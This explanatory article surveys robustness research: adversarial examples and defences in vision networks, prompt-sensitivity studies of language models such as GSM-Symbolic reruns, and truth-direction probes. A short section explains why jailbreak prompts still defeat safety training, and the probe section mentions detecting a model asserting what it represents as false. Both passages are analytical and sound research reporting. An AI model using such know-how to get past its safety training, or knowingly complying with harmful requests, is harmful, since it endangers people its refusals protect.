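The fast gradient sign method brightens a pixel by a small amount ε if that raises the network's error, and darkens it by ε otherwise. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used this method to change a photo of a panda by about one brightness step per pixel, and the network then classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Stronger attacks such as projected gradient descent take many small steps of this kind, trimming the total change back to ε per pixel whenever a step exceeds it.

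### High dimensions and linearity

Many researchers had suspected that networks were too nonlinear, with erratic behaviour between the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too linear. A unit that computes a weighted sum w · x shifts by w · η when the image changes by η. If the attacker gives every η_i the same sign as the weight w_i, all the terms add up, and the shift is

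w · η = ε · m · n

where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the shift is 10. That is enough to move the output of a sigmoid unit from 0.7% to 99.3%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so if all the weights have size 0.1, the typical shift is only ε · m · √n = 0.1.

If this is right, even a single unit should be easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read such digits easily. A deep network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on images with random noise of the same strength hardly helped, and one network trained this way still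 got 86.2% wrong. Resistance to random changes therefore implies little about resistance to changes chosen to fool the network.

Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected in 2016 that the sum w · x also grows with the number of pixels, so a larger image isn't necessarily easier to attack. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, a linear classifier became no more vulnerable. Having many pixels makes a large shift in the sum possible, but the weights also have to depend on barely visible patterns.

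There is also evidence against the claim about linearity when it is taken literally. Networks built from the usual units divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed these regions along straight lines between images and their altered versions. It found that each image and its altered version lay in different regions, and that the network was more nonlinear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper treats this as a refutation, although an output can change slope many times and still rise fairly steadily. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the one-step attack caused errors on 63–69% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when the limit on the change was anywhere from 2 to 32 brightness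 steps. In a linear network, a change sixteen times as large would shift the output sixteen times as much, so the error rate should have risen much further.

Linearity therefore explains why harmful changes are cheap to find. It leaves open why training produces weights that depend so heavily on faint patterns.

### Patterns that people do not see

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks depend on faint patterns because those patterns really do predict the label. Take a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature f be any number computed from the image. On their definition, the feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed change:

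useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0

robust: E[min over η of y · f(x + η)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network classify images, but small changes to an image can make it misleading. People mostly don't notice such features, but ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that lowers its error.

In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues devised an artificial task that shows how much accuracy a classifier can gain by using many weak features. One clearly visible feature gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 pixels has an average value of 0.03 · y, where y is the label (+1 or −1), and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel reveals almost nothing about the label, but the average of all the pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Gradient descent will therefore produce a classifier that relies on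 the pixels. An attacker can then shift each pixel by 0.06 toward the wrong label, which is far less than the noise but enough to reverse the average and make the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that used only the visible feature would have resisted this attack, but its accuracy without an attack would have been about five points lower.

Ilyas and colleagues looked for non-robust features in real photographs. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and altered each training picture slightly until a network assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled the picture with that class. In one version, the new label was always the next class on the list, so every picture of a dog was labelled "frog", which looked like a mistake to people. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

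The new network correctly labelled 43.7% of the ordinary photographs, where guessing gives 10%. If it had learned from what people can see, it would have labelled real dogs as frogs. When the new labels were chosen at random, it was right on 63.3%. The invisible changes that made a dog count as a frog must therefore have contained patterns that real frogs also have. Networks trained on different photographs of frogs can learn the same patterns, which also explains why an altered image that fools one network can fool another.

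This doesn't explain every attack. In the same year, Preetum Nakkiran showed how to construct changes that fool one network but don't transfer to others. A new network trained on images with these changes learns almost nothing about ordinary photographs. So at least some adversarial perturbations exploit quirks of one network rather than patterns in the world.

### Interference between features

One possible peculiarity is the way a network packs its features into a layer. When features are in superposition, the directions that represent them overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) separates the reading of a feature j into its own activation and the interference from all the others:

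reading_j = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i · v_j)

Here a_i is the activation of feature i and v_i is its direction. On natural images, few features are active at once, so the second term stays small. An attacker can activate features in combinations that no natural image produces.

ResNet-18, a standard vision network, distinguishes 1,000 classes using a layer of 512 dimensions. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.04. If 50 features each overlap with "ostrich" by that amount, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.5, the reading for "ostrich" goes up by 50 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 1, as though an ostrich had appeared. Small changes add up here as they do in the linear explanation, but the changes are to features instead of pixels.

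In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much this matters in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that, in toy networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, the paper tested only the effect of training for robustness. That training also changes much else in a network, so the result is weaker evidence that superposition causes the errors. The paper concludes that superposition is "at least one causal factor" and may be the main one.

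Feature packing cannot be the only explanation. Goodfellow's classifier for 3s and 7s had no hidden layer in which to pack features, yet it misclassified almost all of the altered images. Altered images that fool one network often fool others, but this does not settle whether packing contributes, because networks trained on similar data may also pack their features in similar ways.

The two later explanations have different implications for learned concepts. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network's representation of "frog" differs from the human concept because it responds to evidence that people would not accept as frog-like. If interference is the cause, the network may have a good feature for frogs but read it incorrectly, much as the taxi model had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position.

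### What adversarial training achieves

The obvious remedy is to attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of two errors, one on the original image and one on its altered version:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + η, y)

During training, η, the change added to each image, was recomputed as the network's weights changed. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the weights became easier to interpret. But when the trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

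Networks trained against the one-step attack often failed against stronger ones. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained with projected gradient descent instead. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, their network classified 87% of ordinary pictures and 46% of attacked ones correctly. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had raised these figures to 93.7% and 73.7% with a much larger network and many artificially generated training pictures, and Sajjad Amini and colleagues had modified that network to reach 75.3% under attack. On ImageNet, with half the limit, the best accuracy under attack in 2024 was about 62%.

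Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures. They score about 94% on CIFAR-10 and slightly under 80% on ImageNet, while networks trained without attacks exceed 99% and 90%. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues suggests that this happens because a robust network has to ignore faint but predictive patterns, and so loses the accuracy they would have added. Perfect scores under attack are not the right target. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would level off at about 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly show their original class.

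A network trained to resist adversarial attacks may not resist other changes to an image. Dong Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training made networks more accurate on images with added noise or blur but less accurate on images with fog or low contrast.

### Blur, backgrounds and textures

For natural changes such as fog, which nobody chooses to mislead a particular network, researchers measure the average error over many altered images. An adversarial test instead uses the worst change available for each image. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced a standard test in 2019, with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and digital compression, at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, a widely used network, gets about 76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right but averages about 39% on the corrupted ones. The corrupted photographs keep their original labels, and most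 remain recognisable to people.

Networks can misclassify an object when its background changes because they have learned to use the background as a shortcut, as in the often-repeated story of a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. In 2020, Kai Xiao and colleagues pasted objects from ImageNet photographs onto other backgrounds. With the most misleading background for each object, networks misclassified up to about 88% of objects they could otherwise recognise. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

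A network can rely on a shortcut and still have learned the concept. In a test called Waterbirds, the training pictures nearly always show waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land. A network trained in the usual way is right about 75% of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained only its last layer, using a small set of pictures with balanced backgrounds, and accuracy on that combination rose to about 93%. The earlier layers already contained the information about the bird, but the original last layer had given too much weight to the background.

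Texture is a less obvious shortcut. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which texture and shape disagree, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, the share that named the shape, called the shape bias, was 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50. They then trained the same kind of network on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. Its shape bias rose to 81%, and it was also more robust to many kinds of image corruption.

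The networks had therefore relied on texture because it worked on the training photographs. Later results support this. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained ResNet-50 on images that imitated the development of infant vision. One version came close to human-level shape bias with a modest loss of accuracy.

A network can have a high shape bias and still be poor at recognising shapes. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, although it fails to name the shape in 92% of them. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five top-performing networks on pictures with conflicting cues and no shading. The networks named the shape 35% of the time and the texture 27%, a slight preference for shape. People who had been asked for the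 shape got it right 87% of the time. The instructions made the task easier for people, but the networks would have scored only 62% even if texture answers had also counted as correct.

Networks show a similar weakness when objects are seen from unusual viewpoints. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) found that people who had very little time to look made about as many errors as networks. But networks tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, while people tended to fail on different ones. The networks often relied on misleading details or textures when the object's overall structure would have given the right answer.

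### What broader training data changed

The largest gains against natural shifts came from networks that learn from images and text together. OpenAI's CLIP, published by Alec Radford and colleagues in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions from the internet. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector, another does the same for text, and training brings each image close to its own caption and away from the others. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with those for phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no labelled examples of the classes. It matched a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet on that network's own test and was far ahead when the pictures changed:

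| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76% | 76% |
| Household objects in odd poses and places | 33% | 72% |
| Sketches | 25% | 60% |
| Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 38% | 89% |

Alex Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that CLIP's gain in robustness came mainly from the variety of its training images. Language was another plausible cause, since a caption names the concept and leaves out the background. To test it, they recovered the original captions for more than 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained one network on the captions and another on the usual labels. The network trained on captions was no more robust than the other. The size of the training set and CLIP's training method also explained little of the gain.

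CLIP's robustness to sketches is less impressive as evidence about concepts because its training images included many sketches. A sketch is a distribution shift for a network that has seen only photographs, but not for CLIP. In 2024, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings, paintings and similar pictures from a large training set, and a network trained in CLIP's way on the remaining photographs lost a substantial part of the advantage. Some of CLIP's robustness therefore comes from training on the same kinds of images that were supposed to be new to it.

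Broad data can also teach new shortcuts. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. Text in a web image often names what the image shows. Broad data doesn't protect against attacks either. Christian Schlarmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that CLIP's accuracy fell almost to zero when each pixel could change by two brightness steps.

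### Recognising an object by its overall shape

In a September 2026 paper in *iScience*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to separate the objects' visual cues. Some versions were solid black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur. Others filled the frame with many small copies of the object, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

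Silhouettes are also unfamiliar to a network trained mainly on photographs, while people have seen shadows and road signs all their lives. Poor results on them could mean that a network cannot represent overall shape, or that it has had little need to use it. An experiment described in *MindSet* (2024) controls for this better. Researchers cut up silhouettes and reassembled the pieces in the wrong arrangement, which kept most of the local outline but destroyed the overall shape. People became much worse at recognising the objects, but networks did about as well as on the intact silhouettes, which means they had been using pieces of the outline even when the whole was available. Attempts to train them to use the overall shape failed.

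Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, blames the design of convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, and expects that more data won't fix the problem. Results from Geirhos and colleagues seem to contradict this, because training on new images made networks with the same design prefer shape. But those networks may have learned to rely on pieces of outline instead of patches of texture, and a test that only sets shape against texture would not detect this.

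Networks differ widely on tests that require them to use the whole arrangement of an image's parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used pairs of pictures made from the same patches, rearranged to show two different objects. A network passes only if it recognises both, so local texture doesn't help. Among 86 networks, the best were large transformers such as DINOv2 and some networks trained on images and text. Scale and better training have thus improved sensitivity to shape, but they have not closed the gap with humans on every test. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (2026), Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues asked 50 people and 1,038 networks to recognise everyday objects in highly fragmented pictures. When most of an object's outline was missing, only networks trained on about five billion images began to approach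 human performance.

The kind of training data a network gets may matter as well as the amount. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested networks trained on sequences of views of the same scene and on how the camera moved between them. These networks were the first to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. To predict how a scene will look from another side, a network needs to represent the shapes of the objects in it, not only their textures, which can look much the same on a cat and a cushion.

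## How much do small changes to a prompt still hurt language models?

An attacker can change a photograph by amounts too small for anyone to see. Text offers no such option, since even one altered letter is visible. Researchers who test language models therefore usually call a change small if a careful reader would still solve the task in the same way. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), for example, compares seven kinds of change in 11 models, among them typing errors, stray spaces and replaced words. A wider list also includes changes to the content of a question:

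| Change | Harmless example | Does the right answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | "Q:" instead of "Question:" | Yes |
| Typing error | "How mnay apples are left?" | Yes, unless the error hits a number or name that matters |
| Paraphrase | "How many apples remain?" | Yes, if the new wording means the same |
| Order of options or premises | Paris moves from option A to option C | Yes, although its letter changes |
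| Altered numbers | Ann buys 7 apples instead of 4 | No, but the method does |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Ann's brother prefers pears." | Yes, if the sentence really is irrelevant |
| Text written to mislead | "My friend is sure the answer is 12." | Yes |

The most disputed tests change the numbers in a question or add irrelevant sentences. Either change can make the question harder, or change what it means, without the tester noticing.

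### GSM-Symbolic

In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned each of 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school-level word problems, into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in every template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. They then tested 25 models, most of them small, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

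Scores varied between versions, by about 15 percentage points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the original questions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions were in the training data and that the models were imitating solution steps from it. They wrote, without testing any pupils, that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much.

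Their most striking result came from adding an irrelevant clause to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model did worse with such clauses. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and Phi-3-mini's dropped by more than 65%. When the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same problem without the extra clause, most of the models with reported results improved little, although a few weaker ones improved a lot.

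### Chance and larger numbers

Much of the evidence from altered numbers has not held up. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that scores on 100 questions vary by chance. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / 100)

Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82% on the new questions. If every question were an independent draw, its scores would have a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, and the best and worst of 50 scores would typically lie about 17 points apart. Chance alone could therefore explain the observed gap of 15 points.

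For 21 of the 25 models, the difference between the original and the new questions was not statistically significant. Three models did significantly worse on the new questions, and Llama 3 8B did better. When ICLR Blogposts grouped models together, it found some evidence of a general decline, but the new questions also required harder arithmetic. One template drew the total number of toys from between 100 and 500, although the original problem had 62. Even if Phi-3.5-mini always set that problem up correctly, it would get all three calculations right about 87% of the time with numbers close to the original ones, and 82% of the time with the new numbers. Arithmetic mistakes like these don't prove that a model cannot reason, since people make them too.

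Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models and accounted for some templates being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change. To see how much of the change came from larger numbers, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. A question with 62 and 9 scores 2.7, and one with 300 and 50 scores 4.2. Once they controlled for this total, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

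The remaining failures had different causes. The drop for one small model, phi-2, disappeared when it could write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Another, gemma-2b, recovered when the worked examples began by listing the given quantities. Patterns memorised in training were the best explanation Długosz and colleagues found in only two of the eight cases. All the models had fewer than 30 billion weights, so we can infer little from these results about the strongest models of 2026.

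None of this criticism touched the irrelevant clauses. The drop there was significant for every one of the 25 models.

### When is a clause irrelevant?

That result has a different weakness, because a reader told that five kiwis were unusually small may wonder why the question mentions this and conclude that those kiwis don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a rerun in March 2026 that checked for this problem. Apple had not released the original clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and accepted only 117.

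One accepted clause offered a discount on 50 or more anchors in a problem where the customer buys fewer. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause in which a review found that three of a basketball player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, which could easily change the total. With all 945 clauses, the rerun produced almost the same drop as in 2024. With only the 117 accepted clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

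The size of the original effect therefore depended largely on ambiguous clauses. Even GPT-4o, which did so badly in 2024, handled the clear ones. But 117 questions are too few to rule out a loss of two or three points. The filter is also somewhat circular, because a language model may label a clause ambiguous precisely when it would mislead a language model. When Claude Opus was the judge instead, it accepted 36% of the clauses rather than 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. A panel of human readers would be a better judge of ambiguity than either model.

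### Altered competition problems

School problems have become too easy to separate strong models, so newer tests start from mathematical competitions. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, altered 400 olympiad problems by renaming points, rewording, changing numbers, substituting variables or adding irrelevant material. One problem about sets, for instance, gained a list of random integers and a function that play no part in the solution. They ran five models eight times on both versions:

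| Model | Original problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 63.9% | 61.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8% | 23.0% |

The losses are between 1.8 and 3.5 points, and in number theory three of the five models did slightly better on the altered problems. Some alterations made problems harder for anyone, so even these small losses overstate the models' sensitivity to wording. If the models had mostly been recalling published solutions, they should have lost far more.

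*RIDE* (2025) rewrites problems from two American competitions, with the aim of making them harder, and compares 23 models, including GPT-5. Proprietary models generally lost a smaller share of their accuracy than open ones. Because the rewrites were meant to be harder, the losses reflect both sensitivity to changes in the prompt and ordinary difficulty. The sample is also small, with only 70 original problems.

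Average accuracy can also hide rare failures. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for the variants of a problem that a particular model is most likely to get wrong. They averaged the model's activation vectors on variants it answered correctly, then replaced one name or number at a time, keeping the replacements that moved its activations furthest from that average. The drop in accuracy from the original problems was up to five times as large on the resulting variants as on random ones. Some of the extra errors were arithmetic slips. The models tested, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, are well behind those of 2026.

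Newer models can still fail on particular variants. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, report these examples, each for a single olympiad-level problem:

| Model | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rephrasing | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | Same mathematics in a different setting | 60% | 10% |
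| GPT-OSS-120B | Edits by a mathematician that keep the answer | 70% | 20% |

The researchers chose these cases to show that such failures exist, so the figures are not averages. The percentages are round, so the researchers probably ran each problem about ten times. If so, a fall from six right answers to three could easily be chance, especially in an example picked from many. The fall from 100% to 60% is less likely to be chance, but it also comes from a single problem.

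Štefánik and colleagues also removed a necessary premise from some problems, so the correct answer was that the problem has no solution. Qwen3.5's score on one of these problems fell from 100% to 10%. This failure differs from the others because a model that ignores small changes will also tend to ignore one that matters.

Entrants in their competition use a model's internal activations to predict whether a correct answer will stay correct after small changes to the prompt. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a simple probe predicted this correctly up to 58% of the time, and a method based on the model's confidence did so 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

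### Wording and layout in the models of 2026

The layout of a whole prompt can also have a large effect on a recent model. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to decide whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue. When the prompt included worked examples, the model was right on 83 of 154 clauses (53.9%). When the prompt had only the rule, the clause and a request to answer yes or no, it was right on 143 (92.9%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored above 87% on the task, so not all strong models shared GPT-5.4's problem.

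Examples in a prompt are supposed to help, and these did not change which clauses contain the promise. The higher score with the shorter prompt shows that GPT-5.4 could apply the legal concept, although the first result alone would have wrongly suggested that it lacked the concept. *Confidently Wrong* tried the shorter prompt on only one of the five tasks where GPT-5.4 did unusually badly, so the same change might not work on the other four.

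The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes a general shift in what language models are sensitive to. GPT-3's performance depended heavily on the choice and order of the examples in its prompt. Later models usually don't need examples, but they may be affected by the requested output format, the available tools or how a conversation is divided into turns.

The figures above for typing errors and paraphrase in the strongest models of 2026 cover only one problem each, and reliable averages would be more useful. We lack comparable figures for changes to the order of answer options or premises. We also lack human results on the same altered prompts, so it is unclear whether the changes would hurt people more or less than models.

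### Irrelevant text around a problem

The rerun of the kiwi test added a single clause. In practice, a model may have to work with a long conversation or a pile of retrieved documents. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of text to 11 existing tests: a random document, an unrelated chat, and a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

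| Test | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Similar passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Questions that require several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Customer service for a shop, with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

In mathematics, the loss is at most about six points, or roughly two of the 30 problems. Losses on the other tests are much larger, particularly with similar passages. In a task about documents, the model is supposed to rely on the text it receives, so a passage that resembles the question may act as false evidence rather than background noise. That does not explain the effect of unrelated chat, which nearly halved the customer service score.

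Lee and colleagues describe the drop on the stereotype test as a form of misalignment. But a model that had only become worse at following the question would also score lower, so the drop is poor evidence that its aims had changed. Their headline figure, a loss of up to 80%, comes from an 8-billion-weight model and uses a harmonic mean, a kind of average that one very low score can drag down. That model scored 0.8 on one test, and its loss would be 45% with an ordinary average.

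Irrelevant details in the problem itself still reduce accuracy in languages with less training text. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy on school problems in Bangla when the problems contained two irrelevant details. The English rerun tested other models, and its final result included only clearly irrelevant clauses, so language may explain only part of the difference.

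### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models handle some prompt changes better. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), the larger models of the Llama 2 family, which dates from 2023, separated relevant from irrelevant numbers better than the smaller ones on complex problems, though not consistently on simple ones. Sensitivity to formatting doesn't seem to depend on a model's size, according to earlier work reviewed by Długosz and colleagues. The most capable model also isn't always the most robust. In the study by Lee and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score without added text, but it lost 38% of that score when similar passages were added, compared with 30% for the weaker GPT-OSS-120B.

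Written reasoning before the answer also helps. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bangla problems with distracting details. Ordinary models lost up to 40.7 points. Reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, but wrote about five times as much text.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a reasoning model more robust. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used a very easy counting question. They tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, include as many as five distracting statements, such as one about a probability, and ask how many fruits it has, which is always two.

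They varied the length of the reasoning by telling the model how much to reason and, separately, by collecting five answers to each question and ranking them by length. With both methods, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only when its own answers were ranked by length. A ranking cannot show that length caused the errors, since a model may write more because it is already confused. Length is a more likely cause for Claude Opus 4, because its accuracy also fell when it was told to reason more. Its written reasoning often reached the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, as though it had to use everything in the prompt.

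OpenAI's o3 was steadier, but when the distractors imitated famous paradoxes, it did worse with fewer of them. Gema and colleagues suggest that o3 treated a familiar puzzle as a sign of a hard problem, and that extra statements made the puzzle harder to recognise. If so, o3 was using a shortcut, because famous puzzles are usually hard but this one was not.

These failures are far from universal. Longer reasoning did not hurt performance on standard arithmetic tests, including one of school problems with irrelevant context. When models had to predict grades from several features, longer reasoning tended to make them rely on plausible but misleading ones, and a few worked examples largely corrected this. Worked examples confused GPT-5.4 about contracts but helped here, which makes it hard to give general advice about robust prompts. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and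 later ones may manage their reasoning better.

### Prompts meant to defeat safety training

Some people write prompts to make a model ignore its safety training, and these prompts still sometimes work. Unlike the other failures, these are found by someone searching for them, so a model could refuse harmful requests almost every time in ordinary use and still fail against a person who keeps trying.

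One common explanation is that safety behaviour generalises less widely than ability. A model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text, but learns when to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. It may therefore be able to carry out a harmful request written in a form that its safety training doesn't cover. This explanation fits a model that doesn't recognise the request as harmful, but a model could equally comply because it recognises the harm and doesn't act on it, and its answer alone wouldn't show which happened.

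### Uneven ability

Some models have miscounted an apple and an orange, even though related models now prove new theorems. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, offers a way to think about this unevenness in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. She proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals.

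In the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. He was responding to small, unintended movements by the person asking, and he failed when that person didn't know the answer. Changing a prompt is a similar test for a language model. The tester alters a detail that shouldn't matter to anyone with the ability being tested, and a drop in performance suggests that the earlier success depended on that detail.

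If the mechanisms differ, what people find hard is also a poor guide to what a model will get wrong. For example, one small model solved scrambled 15 puzzles but failed on a board one move from the solution.

Defenders of the models reply that irrelevant details mislead people too. Readers normally assume that a question mentions something for a reason, and it would be unfair to call the same assumption a failure of reasoning in a model. This is a good answer to the kiwi problem, and the rerun supports it, although neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor the rerun compared the models with people. It is less convincing for the apple and the orange, because a distracting statement might make people hesitate, but few would become less sure of the number of fruits the longer they thought about it.

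## Do a model's internal concepts survive a change of context?

A model that gets a reworded question wrong may have lost the concept or failed to apply it. To find out which, researchers train a probe in one context and test it in another, for example training it on isolated statements and testing it in the middle of a conversation. They have studied truth the most, partly because a reliable direction for truth could reveal when a model asserts something it represents as false.

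A probe that fails in the new context may have learned a shortcut, such as the length of the sentences, and its failure is then no evidence about the model. Alternatively, the model may encode the concept along a different direction in the new context. It can also happen that the probe keeps working while the model's answers go wrong, because the model has the concept and doesn't use it. Different experiments identify these failures:

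| Failure | Experiment | Result that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learned a shortcut | Train one probe on both contexts, with examples that separate the shortcut from the concept | A single direction works in both contexts |
| The model encodes the concept differently | Train one probe per context and another on both | Each separate probe works in its own context, but no single direction works well in both |
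| The model doesn't use the concept | Compare the probe with the model's answers, then push the activations along the probe's direction | The probe is right where the answers are wrong, and the push corrects them |

When a probe fails in a new context, it may have learned a shortcut, or the model's encoding of the concept may have changed. A new probe trained in that context would succeed in either case, so its success doesn't show why the old one failed. If the new probe also fails, the model may lack the concept in that context.

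Most of these studies measure a probe by its AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but scores the false ones higher.

### Is there a direction for truth?

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that Llama 2 models have a direction in their activations that separates true from false statements on many topics. They trained probes on statements about which country a city is in, including negated ones, and tested them on negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes were right 96% of the time in the 13-billion-weight model and 99% in the 70-billion-weight one. To check whether the wording could explain this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier that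 received only the words and phrases of the same statements. It was right 50% of the time, so the probes had found something in the activations that the classifier couldn't get from the wording.

Another result from the same comparison is less encouraging. When the training statements said one number was larger than another and the test statements said "smaller than", the wording classifier got every statement wrong. It had presumably learned that a true statement begins with a large number. The probe on the smaller Llama model was right only 7% of the time, so it may have relied on a similar pattern. The probe on the larger model was right 55% of the time.

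### Why probes invert on negated sentences

Probes for truth can also fail when a sentence contains the word "not." In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell true sentences from false ones, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes did this almost perfectly on new sentences of the same kind. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, which means they nearly always scored false sentences higher than true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

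An analysis that Lennart Bürger and colleagues published in 2024 suggests why. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation vector that depends on truth is then roughly

t · a · g + t · p · b · q

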